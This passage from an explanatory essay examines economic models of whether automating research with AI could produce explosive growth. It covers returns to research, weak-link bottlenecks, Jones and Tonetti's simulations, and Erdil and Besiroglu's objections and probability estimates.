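*r* is the least certain number in these models. Bloom and colleagues' figure is an average for a whole economy, and returns vary widely between industries. The figure also describes human researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people entered the profession. Correcting for this raises *r* to about 0.6. AI research wouldn't have this problem, because a company could run many copies of its best model.

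Computing has much higher returns than average. The efficiency of computer chips has doubled about every 18 months, while the number of people working to improve them has grown only a fifth as fast, which implies an *r* of about 5. Some of that progress may have come from discoveries in other industries, in which case the true *r* is lower.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a similar comparison for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They find that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so *r* is probably above 1. If so, AI systems that took over their own development could become far more capable within months, without more chips.

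But good software alone doesn't produce food, houses or new medicines. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that advances in AI may depend on information that people acquire only by doing things in the real world. If so, vast numbers of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate that information.

Different areas of research can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose that *r* is 0.6 in both AI software and chip design (the numbers are invented), and that AI does all the research in both. Neither could keep accelerating alone. But a 1% increase in AI research effort would make software and chips each 0.6% better, and together these would increase AI research effort by about 1.2%. Davidson and colleagues build this kind of feedback into their model. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that, in their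 model, growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This can happen even while there are tasks that AI can't yet do, if automation advances quickly enough.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress. For the other two loops, the estimates are about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are rough judgments, but they suggest that the case for acceleration is stronger when AI can improve and manufacture hardware as well as write code.

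All the estimates of *r* come from periods when research effort grew gradually, so they may not hold when researchers apply them to a world in which it might grow a thousandfold in a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring research returns outside steady growth as future work.

### Limits on doing research in parallel

Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch, has since argued that the standard models leave out an important limit on how much R&D can be done in parallel. In these models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to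 identify, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must follow others.

AI research has the same difficulty. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. Copies of one model are easy to brief because they can start with the same knowledge, but they tend to have the same blind spots.

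Better tools can raise this limit. Faster chips shorten experiments, and better software lets more AI agents cooperate. The outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

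Past growth rates can't show which of these would happen, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. Trammell proposes giving a fixed research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents and observing when adding more agents stops helping. He still thinks automating research would probably cause an explosion, but he regards forecasts of its timing as incomplete.

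Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, if each new generation of AI always took at least a month to develop, the growth curve could not become vertical. Growth could still be faster than exponential, however, and it doesn't need a vertical curve to reach 30% a year.

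Private companies might also choose not to do the research. An inventor profits from a better product only until someone else improves on it, a process economists call creative destruction. If AI makes inventions arrive faster, each one earns money for a shorter time, and investing in research becomes less attractive. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which automating part of research lowers growth for this reason. The effect may be weaker for AI than for human researchers because, as Trammell observes, an AI model presumably won't leave its employer to start a competing firm.

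These objections are strongest when AI automates only research. Erdil and Besiroglu think disappointing returns to research are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, mainly because the number of AI workers could grow even without new ideas. This argument depends on AI being able to do physical work as well as research, and on their uncertain estimate of what an AI worker costs.

### Is there any sign of it yet?

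Trammell and Korinek find no sign of the change in economic data up to 2025. Economic growth is not rising. Machines still can't easily replace workers across the economy, and the share of income going to the owners of capital has risen only modestly, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. They also found little unusual growth in the industries that supply robots and computers, where self-replicating machines might show up first.

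They reply, on behalf of the explosive view, that an acceleration led by research would give little warning. AI might spend several years improving itself and designing new machines before those machines noticeably raised output. This is a fair inference from the models, but it means that ordinary growth figures are weak evidence against an explosion until it is already under way. Early evidence would have to come from research itself. Trammell and Korinek report that spending on AI research has been shifting towards capital, such as computing power, at an accelerating rate. Such a shift would be an early step towards automated research, but companies also buy more chips when human researchers want to run larger experiments.

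Korinek has also worked on shorter-term forecasts with Charles Jones and other colleagues. Their *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) sets out modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual economic growth by then.

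## Could bottlenecks or regulation keep growth moderate?

The models that predict explosive growth mostly assume that AI can do nearly everything people do. If some tasks still need people, those tasks may hold back the rest of the economy. Economists call them weak links, or bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the example of software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones calculates that if everyone had unlimited software today, the economy would be only about 2% richer, because people would still have to do other work, such as building houses and looking after patients.

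This idea is one of the main reasons to doubt explosive growth, and it also comes from Kremer, whose population model supplied the feedback loop behind the case for such growth. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which he also published in 1993, describes production processes in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the result. The title refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

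### How much a weak link matters

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share *s* of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that output is then multiplied by

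(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For software, *s* is 2%. If σ is 0.5, output rises by 2%, as in Jones's example. It rises by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by 6% if σ is 0.75. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

The 2% share covers only what software does now, but AI might also take over office work that people do. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and find that output still rises by less than 20%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones's journal article, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

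The share of US business income that goes to computers is some evidence that σ is low. It has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Jones also mentions radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are more of them today and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

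### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. No data existed on the share of tasks machines performed in each decade, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

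They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. When Jones and Tonetti halved the rate of automation, the minimum gap between machines and people fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to check whether the results are consistent. The finding that automation mattered is still plausible, but its exact contribution is very uncertain.

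Their model of the future contains the same feedback loop as the explosive models, but machines take over tasks gradually, in both factories and laboratories. Human productivity at any given task rises by only 0.5% a year. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two sets of numbers:

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
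| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

These figures come from the March 2026 draft. A later version raises growth in the fast case to 13% by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor.

In the slow case, long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Growth explodes if they can, but eventually falls to about 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we would learn little about which one we were on from decades of ordinary growth.

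Jones and Tonetti regard the fast and slow cases as extremes and expect a mixture of the two. The fast case begins with growth well above its actual rate, while the slow case assumes that AI is no different from earlier automation, which is the point in dispute. Jones and Tonetti call even the fast explosion "notably slow", but an explosion before 2060 would still meet the usual definition of explosive growth, so their disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu is largely about speed.

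### Would AI remove the weak links sooner?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model. It treats all ideas alike, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. It also spreads innovation across every task, but companies would have strong reasons to concentrate on the tasks holding them back. And it assumes that research will work as it did in the past, although AI might help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments.

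The point about concentrating on bottlenecks seems the strongest. As a task becomes scarcer relative to everything else, its price rises and so does the reward for automating it. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input. That alone might change little, because the model already lets machines take over any task once they are cheaper than people. The result would change if AI were good at the tasks that are hardest to automate. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

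Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks he and Jones disagree almost entirely about when robots will match a typical human at general labour. McCluskey expects this around 2030 and reads the slow simulation as implying the 2040s or later. He argues that Jones's low σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Other limits, such as energy, would then constrain growth.

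These tasks include Jones and Tonetti's examples of rewiring an old building and calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. His main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, along with similar trends on other benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly measure cognitive work, and he assumes that physical work will follow. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since the US defence agency DARPA held races for them in 2005. But most of that delay came before modern AI, so it doesn't refute McCluskey's forecast.

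### A hundredfold gain with people still needed

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could become explosive even if some tasks were never automated. Their third argument for explosive growth concerns a level effect, a one-time rise in output that would count as explosive if it happened fast enough.

Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply, and let ρ = (σ−1)/σ. Machines provide unlimited amounts of everything else, and all the workers and equipment that this frees move to the remaining tasks. Output is then multiplied by

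f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If *f* is 10% and ρ is −1 (so σ is 0.5), output rises 100-fold. Growth averages at least 30% a year if this takes about 17.5 years or less. If *f* is 25% and ρ is −2, output rises only 8-fold, which would have to happen within about eight years to reach the same average.

This formula and Jones and Tonetti's look very different but describe nearly the same economy. Both make the automated tasks unlimited. The difference is that Jones and Tonetti's examples leave the remaining tasks with the inputs they had before, while Erdil and Besiroglu multiply those inputs by 1/f. If AI does 90% of tasks, and all tasks start with equal inputs, the two formulas give:

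| σ | Inputs stay where they are | Inputs move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |

The truth probably lies between the columns. Many office workers could retrain as carers or electricians, but warehouses and printing presses can't be converted to that work. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation lets workers move, so the left-hand column makes weak links look more restrictive than they are in that model.

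The two pairs of economists also choose different values of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu use a review that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite another review with an average of 0.3. They add that such estimates are too high for their purpose, because they include firms' ability to switch tasks from workers to machines, while the formula requires the elasticity between the tasks themselves. This seems right, and it makes Erdil and Besiroglu's most dramatic figures less plausible. But the right-hand column shows that even a σ of 0.2 allows an 18-fold gain if people can move.

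Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments. If AI multiplied the inputs to each task by ten instead of making them unlimited, output could rise tenfold at most, even with full automation. They also estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Large gains would require far more chips or more efficient ones.

Epoch's *GATE* (2025) combines computing power, algorithms and automation in a single simulation of the economy. Users can adjust its parameters and add policy interventions to see how the projected effects of AI change.

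### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine reasons why AI that could replace human labour might still not produce explosive growth. They judged how likely each was to prevent it, using a scale on which "unlikely" means 10–33% and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
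| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit production | Very unlikely |

Some of these objections depend on the size of *f*. People may always want human therapists, just as they still watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences might cover 5–10% of tasks, which would still allow an enormous rise in output. If AI were so unreliable that a person had to check every important decision, *f* might be 25%. They accept that this could block explosive growth if tasks were also very hard to substitute for one another.

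A more general reason for doubt is that electricity, cars and the internet did not raise the long-run growth of income per person above its usual 2% a year. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next to do so. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of the earlier inventions turned labour into something firms could buy more of. This is a good answer if AI replaces nearly all labour, but not if it replaces only part of it.

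Slow automation deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition could take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Over 40 years, a 10,000-fold rise in output would average 26% growth a year, and a 100-fold rise only 12%. But the last tasks to be automated hold back all the others, so steady automation brings slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation follows the same pattern.

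### Land and energy

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually limit growth, but they calculate that output could grow about 100-fold before it ran out of energy or land, even if efficiency never improved. That leaves room for almost two decades of growth at 30% a year. By their figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

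These limits are generous, since nobody could build on all the habitable land, much of which grows food, or capture all the sunlight. The more immediate question is how quickly people can build power stations and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak, so explosive growth would need only twice the peak rate. But China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, and it could import much of what it lacked. The world as a whole can't do either, although AI might speed up construction.

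They also estimate the risk from history alone. By their account, growth rates have risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30-fold) since the agricultural era, and during that rise the economy met one new bottleneck, the limit on population growth. A statistical rule for predicting rare events then gives the chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold again:

1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

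This number relies on the historical acceleration, whose size and shape are in doubt. The size does not change the result much, since an acceleration of one order of magnitude gives 50% and an acceleration of two gives 33%. The larger weakness is that the estimate is based on a single bottleneck, which appeared under very different conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a figure substantially below 40%, mainly because returns to labour and capital today are well above the minimum that their growth condition requires.

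### Regulation

Governments could restrict the largest training runs, which need so much computing power that they are hard to hide. They could also require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last. AI could bring enormous wealth and military power, so countries would have strong reasons not to cooperate on restricting it. Training a given system also takes less computing power as software improves, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance.

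They therefore expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. The comparison with arms control fits the development of AI better than its use. A government can build a bomb in a few secret facilities, but it couldn't hide an economy growing by 30% a year. That growth would require new power stations and factories, and permission to use AI in ordinary workplaces. Rules on construction and workplace use look more like the regulation of nuclear power, which has imposed heavy costs on a useful technology.

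Their historical example has a similar weakness. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out both. The smuggling shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad. But England was not trying to limit the use of machines at home, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a government could do that.

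Still, regulation would have to cover most of the world to keep world growth moderate. Suppose that a country with 5% of world output allowed unrestricted automation and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3% (the numbers are invented). After about nine years, that country would be large enough to push world growth above 30%. Other governments would see this coming and have to decide whether to relax their own rules. However, the country would need enough land, energy and imported equipment to keep growing.

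Weak links may also affect how strictly governments regulate AI. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because damaging one essential system, such as the financial network, can cause great harm. If so, voters might see serious accidents before they saw much extra income, which would make it easier for governments to impose restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that AI is too valuable to restrain would then be weakest in the early years, when governments were writing the rules.

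### The overall estimate and economists' forecasts

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33–66% on their scale, if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

If the objections were independent, the middle of each range Erdil and Besiroglu give would imply only about a 24% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. They put the chance at about 50%, explaining that the objections are correlated. An AI that is very good at solving problems, for instance, could help with both energy shortages and difficult research. This reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured the correlation, so the increase from 24% to about 50% is a matter of judgment.

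FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises Davidson, as well as Erdil and Besiroglu, for relying on the "AK" model, in which output rises in proportion to capital. FAI also expects AI to accelerate growth, but by far less than they do. The choice of model may matter less than this criticism suggests, because Jones and Tonetti's model also becomes a version of AK once machines can do every task. Growth in their simulations is slower because machines take a long time to reach that point.

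Economists' estimates for the next few years are much lower than 30%. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and got 0.7 points. The modest scenario from Korinek and colleagues is similarly small. These estimates are for partial automation over a few years, so they don't contradict a forecast of what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

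In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Faster progress in AI would therefore not necessarily bring economists into agreement. McCluskey's dispute with Jones is unusual because it is mostly about when capable robots will exist.
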